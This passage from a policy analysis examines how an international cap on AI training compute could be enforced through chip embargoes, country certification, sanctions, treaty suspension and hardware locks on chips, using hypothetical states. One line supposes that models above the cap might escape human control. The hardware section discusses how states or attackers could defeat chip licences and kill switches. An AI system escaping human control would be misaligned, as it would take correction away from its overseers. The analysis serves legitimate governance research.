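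A gentler version would restrict only chips suitable for training. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a proposal by members of a research group for a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers stop making such chips. They would still make chips that run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. As a penalty, this would let the parties deny Corvia training chips without cutting off the hospitals and businesses that depend on finished models. It would take time to work, because the chips already in use would first have to wear out or be phased out.

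### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) would make a country's access to chips and markets depend on how well it regulates AI. In their plan for jurisdictional certification, an international AI organisation would certify countries that regulate AI to an agreed standard, but would not inspect individual companies or projects. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised hardware to those countries. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate.

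Suppose Corvia loses its certificate because it lets companies release dangerous models without testing them. Arden would have to stop importing Corvian AI products, and perhaps also Corvian cars designed with them. If Belmark kept buying these goods, it would risk losing its own certificate, so each country has a reason to join the exclusion even if it has no quarrel with Corvia. The import rule would be much harder to apply to the cars than to a chatbot, since AI may leave no trace in a product it helped design.

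In December 2026, Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, proposed a newer version in *Foreign Affairs*. Trager (2026) sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. He thinks a summit or ministerial declaration could create a standards body within months. Its members might agree to ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its successors only under strict supervision. Each state would write the standards into its own law. The body would certify the countries that did so and name those that did not, and members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards.

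Trager's argument relies on the concentration of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany precision optics, South Korea memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan materials. He also argues that compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. For example, other countries would not need to send inspectors to California to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents.

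That is true of the written law, but a regulator may not enforce it. Corvia could pass a strong testing law and then give its regulator only three employees. Trager also proposes collecting data from companies that sell computing power and having leading developers share information directly. This would help, but the companies may have the same reasons as their governments to conceal a problem. He expects that China and the United States would probably join, especially if their trading partners did, but Trump's rejection of global control over AI at the United Nations in September casts doubt on this.

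### What blacklists have achieved in finance

Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF assesses countries' laws and regulators and publishes two lists. The grey list names countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses, and the blacklist names those with the most serious failings. Members must apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries.

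Private banks do much of the enforcement. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face huge fines and lose its ability to clear dollar payments, so it may avoid business with a listed country. Wagman, who once chaired the system's risk group, argued in Fortune (2026) that it changed behaviour on a large scale because it spread responsibility across governments and companies. She thinks this approach suits AI better than a treaty that would take decades to ratify.

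Trager reports that FATF has grown from 16 members to 40 and that about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. These figures show that countries want to avoid exclusion, but they are little evidence of whether the lists work. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In 2016, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used bank payment data and found a smaller effect. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.

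The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than other countries did. This supports Trager's belief that the threat of lost business can get countries to pass laws. These laws may not reduce laundering much, and their effect is harder to measure than their passage because launderers hide what they do.

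Iran and North Korea have spent years on FATF's blacklist without changing course. FATF has never placed the United States on either of its lists, even though its 2016 evaluation rated the country non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies. Because banks depend on the dollar, they could hardly refuse to deal with the United States as they can with a small country.

AI companies would also need a reason to avoid listed countries. Banks do so because their own regulators may punish them for one bad customer. A cloud company that rents computing power to Corvia faces no comparable risk unless its home government imposes heavy fines for serving customers in uncertified countries. Without such fines, an AI blacklist would amount to little more than public criticism.

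### Trade bans and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol prohibits trade in ozone-depleting substances between parties and non-parties. The ban depends only on whether a country is a party, so no state has to decide that an outsider deserves punishment. Nearly every state eventually joined, though aid for poorer countries also made membership attractive.

The ban worked under fairly easy conditions. Manufacturers developed substitutes for most of the chemicals, so a country that joined could still have refrigerators. A government that stayed out was protecting a chemical industry that would soon be worth less. By contrast, a country that gives up training beyond the cap may have no substitute for the capability it loses, and that capability becomes more valuable once everyone else has stopped.

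A trade ban takes away a chemical plant's export customers, and with them much of its reason to produce. But a forbidden AI model can be useful to its own government even if nobody abroad buys access to it, so a trade ban would discourage a company seeking profit more than a defence ministry seeking an advantage.

### How often economic sanctions succeed

The broader record of sanctions is mixed, and scholars disagree about how to count successes. The best-known survey, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and two colleagues, third edition, 2007), found that sanctions succeeded in 70 of 204 cases, or 34%. It scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

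Sanctions succeeded more often when they sought a modest change of policy (22 of 43 cases) than when they were meant to impair a country's military power (9 of 29) or stop a military adventure (4 of 19). If this pattern carried over to AI, sanctions would be more likely to make a government submit an overdue register of chips than to make it end a secret program it considered vital to its security.

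Robert Pape thought even these rates were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the survey's previous edition. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation for the concession was more convincing. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the 40, the target had made no real concession in 8, and 6 were not economic sanctions as he defined them. He could not determine the cause in 3 more, which left 5 successes out of 115, or about 4%.

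Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the survey, replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace force, whereas she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contribute to a result. If the parties to an AI agreement also have inspectors, diplomacy and the threat to abandon the cap, sanctions only have to add to the pressure. But if an embargo is the treaty's only response to a training run that violates it, Pape's discouraging count is more relevant.

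Both counts may omit the cases where sanctions work best. If Corvia backs down when Arden threatens an embargo, Arden never imposes one, and a survey of imposed sanctions may not record the episode. Later researchers therefore collected data on threats as well. Using such data, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan found in 2009 that sanctions by several states succeeded more often than sanctions by one, contrary to several earlier studies. This finding supports Hathaway and Shapiro's advice to bring in every party, although states may also find it easier to combine against a weak target.

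Sanctions can take years to work, while a forbidden training run may take only days, so for AI their slowness is a more serious problem than their rate of success. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in March 1992 to make it hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. Every UN member had to cut air links and arms sales, and the Council later added a freeze on Libyan funds. Libya gave up the suspects in April 1999. On most accounts the sanctions succeeded, but they took seven years. South Africa faced a voluntary arms embargo for fourteen years before the Council made it mandatory in 1977.

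### American chip controls on China

US restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, in place since October 2022, are the closest real test of denying hardware. The controls are not a penalty for breaking an agreement, and China could not end them by accepting a cap on training. They therefore show how far an embargo can limit a country's capability, but not whether offering chips would persuade it to comply.

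Deciding which chips to ban is part of the difficulty. The 2022 rules set limits partly on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, that stayed within them. The US government banned the H800 a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 of them to train the model on which it built DeepSeek-R1. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, nonetheless named the chip embargo, rather than money, as its main problem. The controls evidently had an effect, but they did not stop a Chinese company from training past the limit that the MIRI draft would set.

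In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the smuggling can be observed directly. If 1% of the central estimate, or 1,400 chips, ended up in one hidden data centre and each performed like an H100, they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three weeks. An embargo that stops most chips can therefore slow a country's AI industry and still leave it with more than enough chips for one prohibited training run.

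Another gap in the restrictions was that Chinese customers could rent computing power in overseas data centres. The American Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on 16 November 2026, and the new measures also cover chips in those data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. Bessent said China had placed few orders because it was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

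Bessent has an obvious interest in saying that American policy is working. Still, the small number of orders for a legal chip suggests that Beijing would now accept slower progress in return for independence from American suppliers, though it doesn't show that Chinese companies have enough chips of their own. A threat to withhold H200s won't have much effect if Beijing no longer wants them.

### The cost to sellers and the search for other suppliers

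An embargo also hurts the country that imposes it. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, refusing to sell Corvia 100,000 chips would cost the seller about $3.1 billion in revenue. The political scientist McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that a sharp break between the American and Chinese economies would cost the United States over $1 trillion in sales in a decade. He adds that separating the semiconductor industry alone would hurt firms in allied economies, above all Taiwan. These warnings apply mainly to a broad embargo. The parties could limit theirs to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and share the losses instead of leaving them to one exporting country.

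The effect on domestic production is harder to avoid. Once Corvia's government has seen that others can cut it off, it has a reason to build its own chip factories even if it never intends to cheat. Guaranteed access for members that comply would reduce that incentive, and inspections of new factories would keep any extra production visible. Neither helps much with a country that has already decided to leave. But the chip supply chain is unusually hard to copy. According to Mint, the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and each one fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss.

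McFaul expects developing countries to buy cheaper Chinese AI models regardless of what the United States thinks of them, particularly if it offers no alternative. If Chinese suppliers stayed outside an embargo, Corvia could switch to them, though the quality might be lower. The MIRI draft proposes that the United States and China run the export controls together. That would close off most alternatives for a third country, but it would give the other parties no leverage over the United States or China.

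LaForge and Orr put more faith in buyers. According to PYMNTS, they think countries including India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members could jointly set safety conditions for AI companies. A company might well accept outside audits to keep its customers there. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that middle powers can draft standards and give them legitimacy but cannot enforce a pause. Both could be right, because pressure from buyers may be enough to secure testing before release, which costs a company far less than giving up the next generation of models.

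### Whether trade law allows it

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid bans on imports and exports and require members to treat one another's goods equally. Allowing chip sales to Corvia but not to Dunmore appears to break both rules if all the countries involved are WTO members. The law of countermeasures might justify some restrictions against a party that broke the AI agreement, but Dunmore did not violate any obligation by staying out of it.

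Governments usually defend trade restrictions at the WTO by invoking the exception for essential security interests. The United States maintains that each country decides for itself when the exception applies. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that panels may review such claims, though it accepted Russia's. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, but a complaint doesn't suspend the controls. The WTO's appeal body has also had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the result by appealing.

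An earlier dispute is a better guide for certification schemes. In 1998 the appeal body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporters but not others. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that allowed imports from countries with comparably effective programs. An AI certificate would likewise be easier to defend if any country could earn one, including by means other than the exact law the certifiers preferred.

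The Security Council could remove the conflict between sanctions and trade agreements by making the sanctions mandatory. As Hathaway and Shapiro explain, the UN Charter overrides other treaties, so mandatory sanctions would take priority. But all five permanent members would have to consent, including the two most likely to be accused of a serious breach.

### When the offender controls the supply

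The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States at roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15% and the EU at about 5%. If an agreement punished breaches by withholding computing power, then after a breach by the United States, countries with very little computing power would have to withhold it from the country with the most.

Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling, and the arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote in 2011. The United States supplied 58.2% of Antigua's imports in 2007 and also provided for its security, so retaliation would have hurt Antigua far more than the United States. Hathaway and Shapiro conclude that the more a country contributes to a common arrangement, the more its partners lose by excluding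 it, and the more tempted they are to overlook its violations.

The United States depends on other countries for parts of its supply. It needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in many electronic components. In October 2025 China announced broad new export controls on rare earths. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce in which China suspended those controls and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to more Chinese companies. Pressure on supply can therefore win concessions from Washington, although in this case it came from a similarly powerful rival and was meant to loosen export controls.

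Even a complete cut-off would act slowly. If suppliers stopped sending new chips to the United States and China's computing power kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's model, China would need about 14 months to catch up from a 15% share to the United States' 75%. American companies could keep using all their existing chips in the meantime.

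## Suspending the agreement or a member's rights

Cutting off Corvia's chips leaves the treaty unchanged. After a serious breach, the other parties may want to go further and suspend either the treaty itself, which releases states from duties, or Corvia's membership rights, which leaves those duties in place.

### What the Vienna Convention allows after a breach

If the agreement has no rule of its own, Article 60 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention determines who may suspend it. Suspension under Article 60 requires a material breach, which is either a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow. A training run above the cap would violate an essential provision. Submitting a chip register late probably would not, though hiding a large cluster might. Lawyers disagree about whether a violation of an essential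 provision must itself be significant. If a Corvian company exceeded the cap by 1%, Arden could claim a material breach, and Corvia could reply that the overrun was trivial.

The other parties may suspend or terminate the treaty if they all agree, either in their relations with Corvia or among all parties. Corvia has no say in the decision, but an ally that is also a party could block it.

A party specially affected by the breach can act alone, but it may only suspend the treaty between itself and Corvia. Belmark might qualify if the forbidden Corvian model had broken into Belmark's power grid.

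Finally, any party except Corvia may suspend the treaty for itself, towards all the other parties, if the treaty is of a kind where a material breach by one party radically changes every party's situation as regards continuing to keep the treaty.

Being specially affected by the breach would not release Belmark from the cap. Belmark could turn away Corvia's inspectors and still admit Arden's, but it couldn't exceed the cap only in relation to Corvia, because the model it trained would affect Arden and Dunmore too. A state that wants to lift its own cap without everyone's agreement therefore has to show that the breach radically changed every party's position.

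### Whether one breach changes everyone's position

The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention, wrote the radical-change rule with disarmament treaties in mind. A state that disarmed because its rivals did may not be safe if it must wait for unanimity while one of them rearms. The case for treating a training cap the same way depends on two further claims about the parties.

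One assumption is that each party's restraint depends on the restraint of the others. This is plainly true of the United States and China, since either would expect the other to overtake it if it paused alone. It is less obvious for Dunmore, which has no company able to train at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The cap barely constrained Dunmore before or after Corvia's breach, yet the rule applies only if the breach changes every party's position. The best reply is that Dunmore also accepted inspectors and limits on its chips in return for safety from everyone else's models. The Convention's test also depends on the character of the treaty, so one party with little at stake may not affect the result.

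The other claim is that a breach radically changes the parties' reasons for performing the treaty. If they agreed to the cap to stop one another from gaining a military advantage, a rival's breach removes much of the reason for restraint. If they agreed because any model above the cap might escape human control, Corvia's run makes everyone less safe, but Arden still has the same reason not to train such a model, since a second dangerous model would not protect it from the first. Most governments would probably have both motives, and a treaty whose preamble mentioned only loss of control would give them a weaker case for suspension.

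A cap that includes the leading AI states probably meets the test. This is worrying because a single breach by Corvia could then entitle Arden, Belmark and Dunmore each to lift the cap for itself without consulting the others.

An incident-sharing pact probably does not meet this test. If Corvia hides an accident, its partners lose a warning, but Arden's warnings are still as useful to Belmark and no harder for Arden to send. Arden might object that its reports reveal weaknesses in its own systems to Corvia, which now gives nothing in return. That is a reason to stop sending reports to Corvia, but not to Belmark. Arden may suspend its reports to Corvia if it is specially affected or if all the other parties agree.

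### Countermeasures

Suspension under the Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice. An injured state can often respond sooner with a countermeasure, an act short of force that would otherwise be unlawful but is permitted to make a wrongdoer comply. Suspension releases Arden from a duty, whereas a countermeasure leaves the duty in place but legally excuses Arden from performing it while Corvia's breach continues.

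The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out when a state may respond to a breach by suspending its own obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law. Suppose Arden has promised to sell chips to Corvia and wants to stop because Corvia has broken the AI agreement. Arden must first call on Corvia to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate. In an urgent case, it may stop sales before making the announcement and the offer. The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Arden must resume sales once Corvia complies, and it may not use or threaten force.

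These conditions make it very hard to justify a forbidden training run as a countermeasure. Arden may direct a countermeasure only at Corvia, but it also owes Belmark and Dunmore compliance with the cap. A training run is also difficult to reverse, since Arden could delete the model but could hardly prove that no copy remained. Withholding chips from Corvia avoids both problems.

The articles preserve the right of states that are not directly injured to take "lawful measures", but leave open whether these include countermeasures, because the Commission found too little consistent practice to settle the point. Governments still disagree. In 2019 Estonia supported letting uninjured states take countermeasures against cyber operations, while France rejected this.

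This question may not matter for a training cap, because the articles treat every party as injured if a breach radically changes every party's position, which is almost the same test as in Article 60. It could matter a great deal for incident sharing. If Corvia hid an accident that hurt only Belmark, and Belmark was too small to put pressure on Corvia, it is uncertain whether Arden could lawfully break a promise to Corvia on Belmark's behalf. The agreement could remove this uncertainty by listing the benefits that every party may withhold after a breach.

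### Russia's suspension of New START

New START was a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation but not withdrawing. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but, according to Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*, no provision for suspension.

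According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Russia ended the twice-yearly exchange of data and the regular notifications about the location and status of its weapons. It also continued to refuse inspections, as it had since August 2022. It promised to keep within the treaty's numerical limits and to go on announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The Arms Control Association reported that a Russian official called the decision to respect the limits "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill".

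Russia gave two legal grounds for suspension. According to Lawfare, Russian officials cited Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which permits suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances, and argued that American support for Ukraine was such a change. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, and Marshall Brown replied that this support did not affect the basis of the treaty or transform Russia's obligations under it. Russia also accused the United States of a material breach, and its Foreign Ministry repeated the claim in *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026).

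Washington called the suspension legally invalid, but that did not bring the inspectors back. The United States also did not recognise Russia's 2007 suspension of a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) notes that this made no material difference to Russia's conduct.

The American response to the New START suspension followed the rules on countermeasures closely. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four steps: the United States withheld its data update in March 2023, and from June it also withheld notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped providing flight data from missile launches. It told Russia in advance and offered to reverse the measures if Russia complied again. It also kept to the treaty's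 limits on weapons and published its overall totals in May.

Both sides therefore suspended most of the checking but said they would keep the restraints. As far as outsiders could tell, they did so for a while. In the weeks after Putin's announcement, the Pentagon repeatedly said it saw no change in Russia's strategic forces. But the United States was already less certain about the number of warheads. Russia had declared 1,549 in September 2022, one below the limit. The Arms Control Association reported that, without inspections, Washington could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout that year, although Washington thought Russia was probably below it at the end.

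The same kind of suspension would do more damage to an AI agreement. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, even if they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. They can also find a large data centre, but the centre may look much the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving an approved one. If Arden responded to a breach by expelling Corvia's inspectors, Corvia would soon suspect that Arden had lifted its cap too. An AI agreement should therefore protect both the cap and inspections from suspension.

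Neither country reversed its measures before New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Putin had offered in September 2025 to respect the limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. In mid-November there was still no replacement. Trump wanted a treaty that included China, and Beijing was reluctant to join. Russian law had left the decision to return entirely to the president. An agreement could at least require a suspending state to give conditions for its return and to renew the suspension at fixed intervals.

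### Syria's loss of its vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides the clearest example of suspending a member's rights. After Syria missed its 90-day deadline for declaring its remaining weapons, the conference of all the parties voted on 21 April 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that this was the first suspension of a member's rights since the OPCW began work in 1997.

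The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation's conference and Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body or their subsidiaries. Syria kept all its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suspending the convention itself towards Syria would have released it from its duties to declare and destroy its weapons, which the other parties wanted it to perform.

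The penalty did not change the Assad government's behaviour. In November 2023, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023) recorded that Syria had still not completed any of the required measures. The conference then recommended that members stop supplying Syria with ingredients for chemical weapons and equipment that could help make them.

Syria began to cooperate after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites to inspectors and corrected Syria's declaration, and the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, but 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still unresolved in late June, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The conference had made early restoration possible in November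 2025 by letting the Council take account of progress. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this set no precedent.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors confirmed in August that 42 previously undeclared bombs had been destroyed. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that Syria was still seeking an end to the remaining exceptional measures in November.

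The suspension probably deserves little credit for this progress, since the new government wanted better relations with the West for many other reasons. Still, the suspension required little effort from the other parties and let them offer to restore rights in return for cooperation. An AI agreement could from the start allow rights to be restored in part, so that a new government could regain some of them before resolving all its predecessor's violations.

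Losing a vote matters only to a state that has one and values it. Under the MIRI draft, most parties would have no vote on the Executive Council, and its two members could veto the penalty. A powerful state can also retaliate against the organisation. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its budget contributions in 2017, and the assembly restored the rights in 2019 although Russia still held Crimea.

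### Keeping the cap and withdrawing the benefits

Suspending the treaty is a poor remedy for a breach of an AI limit. Suppose Corvia breaches the cap by training a model with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Arden responds by suspending the cap and training one of the same size. Belmark then faces two states with larger models than its own, and it may suspend the cap as well. Each step after Corvia's could be lawful, but together they would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

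The alternative is to suspend the violator's membership benefits and keep every member's restraints in place. A treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60, so the parties could agree that a violation never releases anyone from the cap or from inspections. A violation by Corvia would then release the others only from their promises to Corvia, such as selling it chips, sharing safety research or opening their markets.

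This makes retaliation safer but also weaker. In the repeated game, Arden deterred Corvia by threatening to race. If Arden keeps to the cap, Corvia goes on receiving the higher payoff from cheating, T, even after Arden catches it, and loses only the benefits, worth b a month. Complying then pays at least as well as cheating if

b × d<sup>L</sup> ≥ T − R,

where d is the monthly discount factor, L is the number of months before the benefits stop, and R is the payoff from mutual restraint without the benefits. The table gives the smallest sufficient value of b when d is 0.9 and R is 3.

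| Months before benefits stop | Starting case (T = 5) | Cheating endangers the cheater (T = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 7.1 | 1.8 |

If the benefits stop only after a year, they must be worth about three and a half times the monthly gain from cheating to deter it. Withdrawing them is therefore most likely to deter a country that depends on foreign chips, expects only a modest gain from cheating, and would soon be caught. It is also a good response to late registers and missing test results, which bring a government little advantage.

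The other parties must also be safe while they wait. If Corvia has one model slightly above the cap and cannot obtain more chips, Arden can probably stay within the cap safely. If the United States or China were training far above it, the other would be unlikely to comply for long, whatever the treaty required, and a clause forbidding suspension might lead it to withdraw.

A compromise would be to let the others raise the cap by a limited amount. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons but allowed its parties to exceed this if a state outside the treaty did so. Japan had refused to sign and would not give assurances about its new ships, so in June 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building battleships of more than 60,000 tons. The clause kept a limit in place for a time, but it did not restrain Japan,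 and war broke out in Europe the following year.

Once inspectors had confirmed the size of Corvia's run, an AI agreement could similarly let Arden match it for a fixed period, under continued monitoring. That would be much less dangerous than removing the cap, and it would fit another Vienna Convention rule, that parties must not obstruct a suspended treaty's resumption. But lowering the cap again would not remove the models trained in the meantime. The parties would have to decide beforehand whether to delete those models, including Corvia's, or keep them in monitored facilities.

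## Disabling chips and using force

An embargo does nothing about the chips Corvia already has. If Corvia keeps training after every penalty, the other parties have two ways left to stop it. They can switch off its chips remotely, if the chips were built to allow this, or they can sabotage, seize or bomb its data centres.

The text of the MIRI draft provides only for sabotage, seizure and attack. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues list three hardware methods the parties could add: chips that stop unless several countries keep approving their use, switches that let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters, and data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them. They left these methods out to keep the draft's deterrence to a minimum.

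### Chips that need permission to run

Engineers call the licensing method offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set number of operations. Once the chip has performed them, it shuts down or slows down until its owner obtains a new licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that runs in firmware, the basic software inside a chip. Each licence carries a digital signature that only a regulator can produce, and the design allows for more than one regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a treaty body could issue the licences.

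The number of signatures required determines who can stop a chip. If Corvia's chips need signatures from all four states, any one of them can switch the chips off by withholding its signature. If they need three, Corvia can sign for itself but needs two others, so a single hostile neighbour can't stop the chips, but Corvia also can't keep them running with the help of only one ally. As with the Iran snapback, access ends unless others act to continue it, so Corvia gains nothing by delaying a vote.

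The length of a licence matters just as much. The firmware design only turns chips on or off, so it cannot block a training run without also stopping ordinary service to customers. With 100,000 chips, at the rate used earlier, a 30-day licence would let Corvia do 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the cap. To stop it at the cap, the others would have to limit each licence to seven hours, and a lost connection would soon cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the data centre. Monthly licences are more practical and could still stop a much larger project. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take the same chips about 290 days, so if the others refused to renew the first licence, Corvia would lose the chips with roughly a tenth of the run done.

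Corvia would also try to remove the lock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that enforces the rules. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip. The second processor could block the chip unless its owner installed an approved update about every three months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that separate parties could design and make the two components. If Chinese engineers built the enclosure and American engineers built the processor, neither country would have to rely entirely on the other's work.

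### Kill switches and data centres abroad

A kill switch works only if someone decides to use it, and it damages the chips permanently. Corvia could defeat a simple version by disconnecting its cluster from outside networks. Designers could make the chips stop when they lose contact, but the chips would then need regular permission to run, as they do under licensing. The switch would also attract attackers, since a hacker who stole the command could destroy much of a country's computing power in minutes. Because of this danger, the sealed enclosure's design isolates the self-destruct mechanism so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

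If the United States and China each had a switch to disable the other's chips, the arrangement would work like an exchange of hostages. Neither would gain much by using its switch first, provided each kept control of its own switch out of the other's reach. But by The Korea Times' figures, if both sides used their switches fully, the United States would lose five times as much computing power as China. Washington might therefore insist that each side expose an equal number of chips, which would leave most American chips outside the arrangement.

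Putting data centres in a third country requires no new technology. If Corvia's largest cluster stood in Dunmore, Dunmore's police could cut the power and lock the doors. The 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, is a rough precedent. But Dunmore might take sides in a dispute, or keep the chips for itself, and Corvia could copy a finished model home before the police arrived. Corvia would also want to keep its military and intelligence computing on its own territory, where nobody could confiscate it.

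### What companies had built by December 2026

Companies have made more progress on finding chips than on disabling them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that engineers have demonstrated on H100s. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

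Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets data centre operators check where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, and that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require some overseas cloud companies to use it. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

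With these measures, the United States would know that a chip had gone missing, but they would not stop the chip from working. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which every advanced chip would have to check its licence before operating. That licence would still be an American one, and published work on chips that need several countries' approval consists mainly of designs so far.

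Paid licences for computer hardware already exist. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with extra functions that buyers pay to unlock. But a government with a secret AI project has a very good reason to spend millions of dollars breaking such a lock, while an ordinary customer has little.

### Why governments might refuse the locks

Security engineers can check a lock's rules mathematically, but it is harder to prove that its physical protection works. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that existing tamper-proofing may be too weak for an agreement with such high stakes. An attacker could also compromise the factory and build a hidden way around the lock into the chips. In 1993 the American government promoted an earlier hardware control, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials decode them. A year later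 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the officials' access and still encrypt their calls.

Existing chips without locks are a more immediate problem. The 2024 firmware design is intended as an update for chips already sold, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install it. A state could also stockpile unlocked chips before the rule took effect, so licensing new chips does not remove the need to find the old ones.

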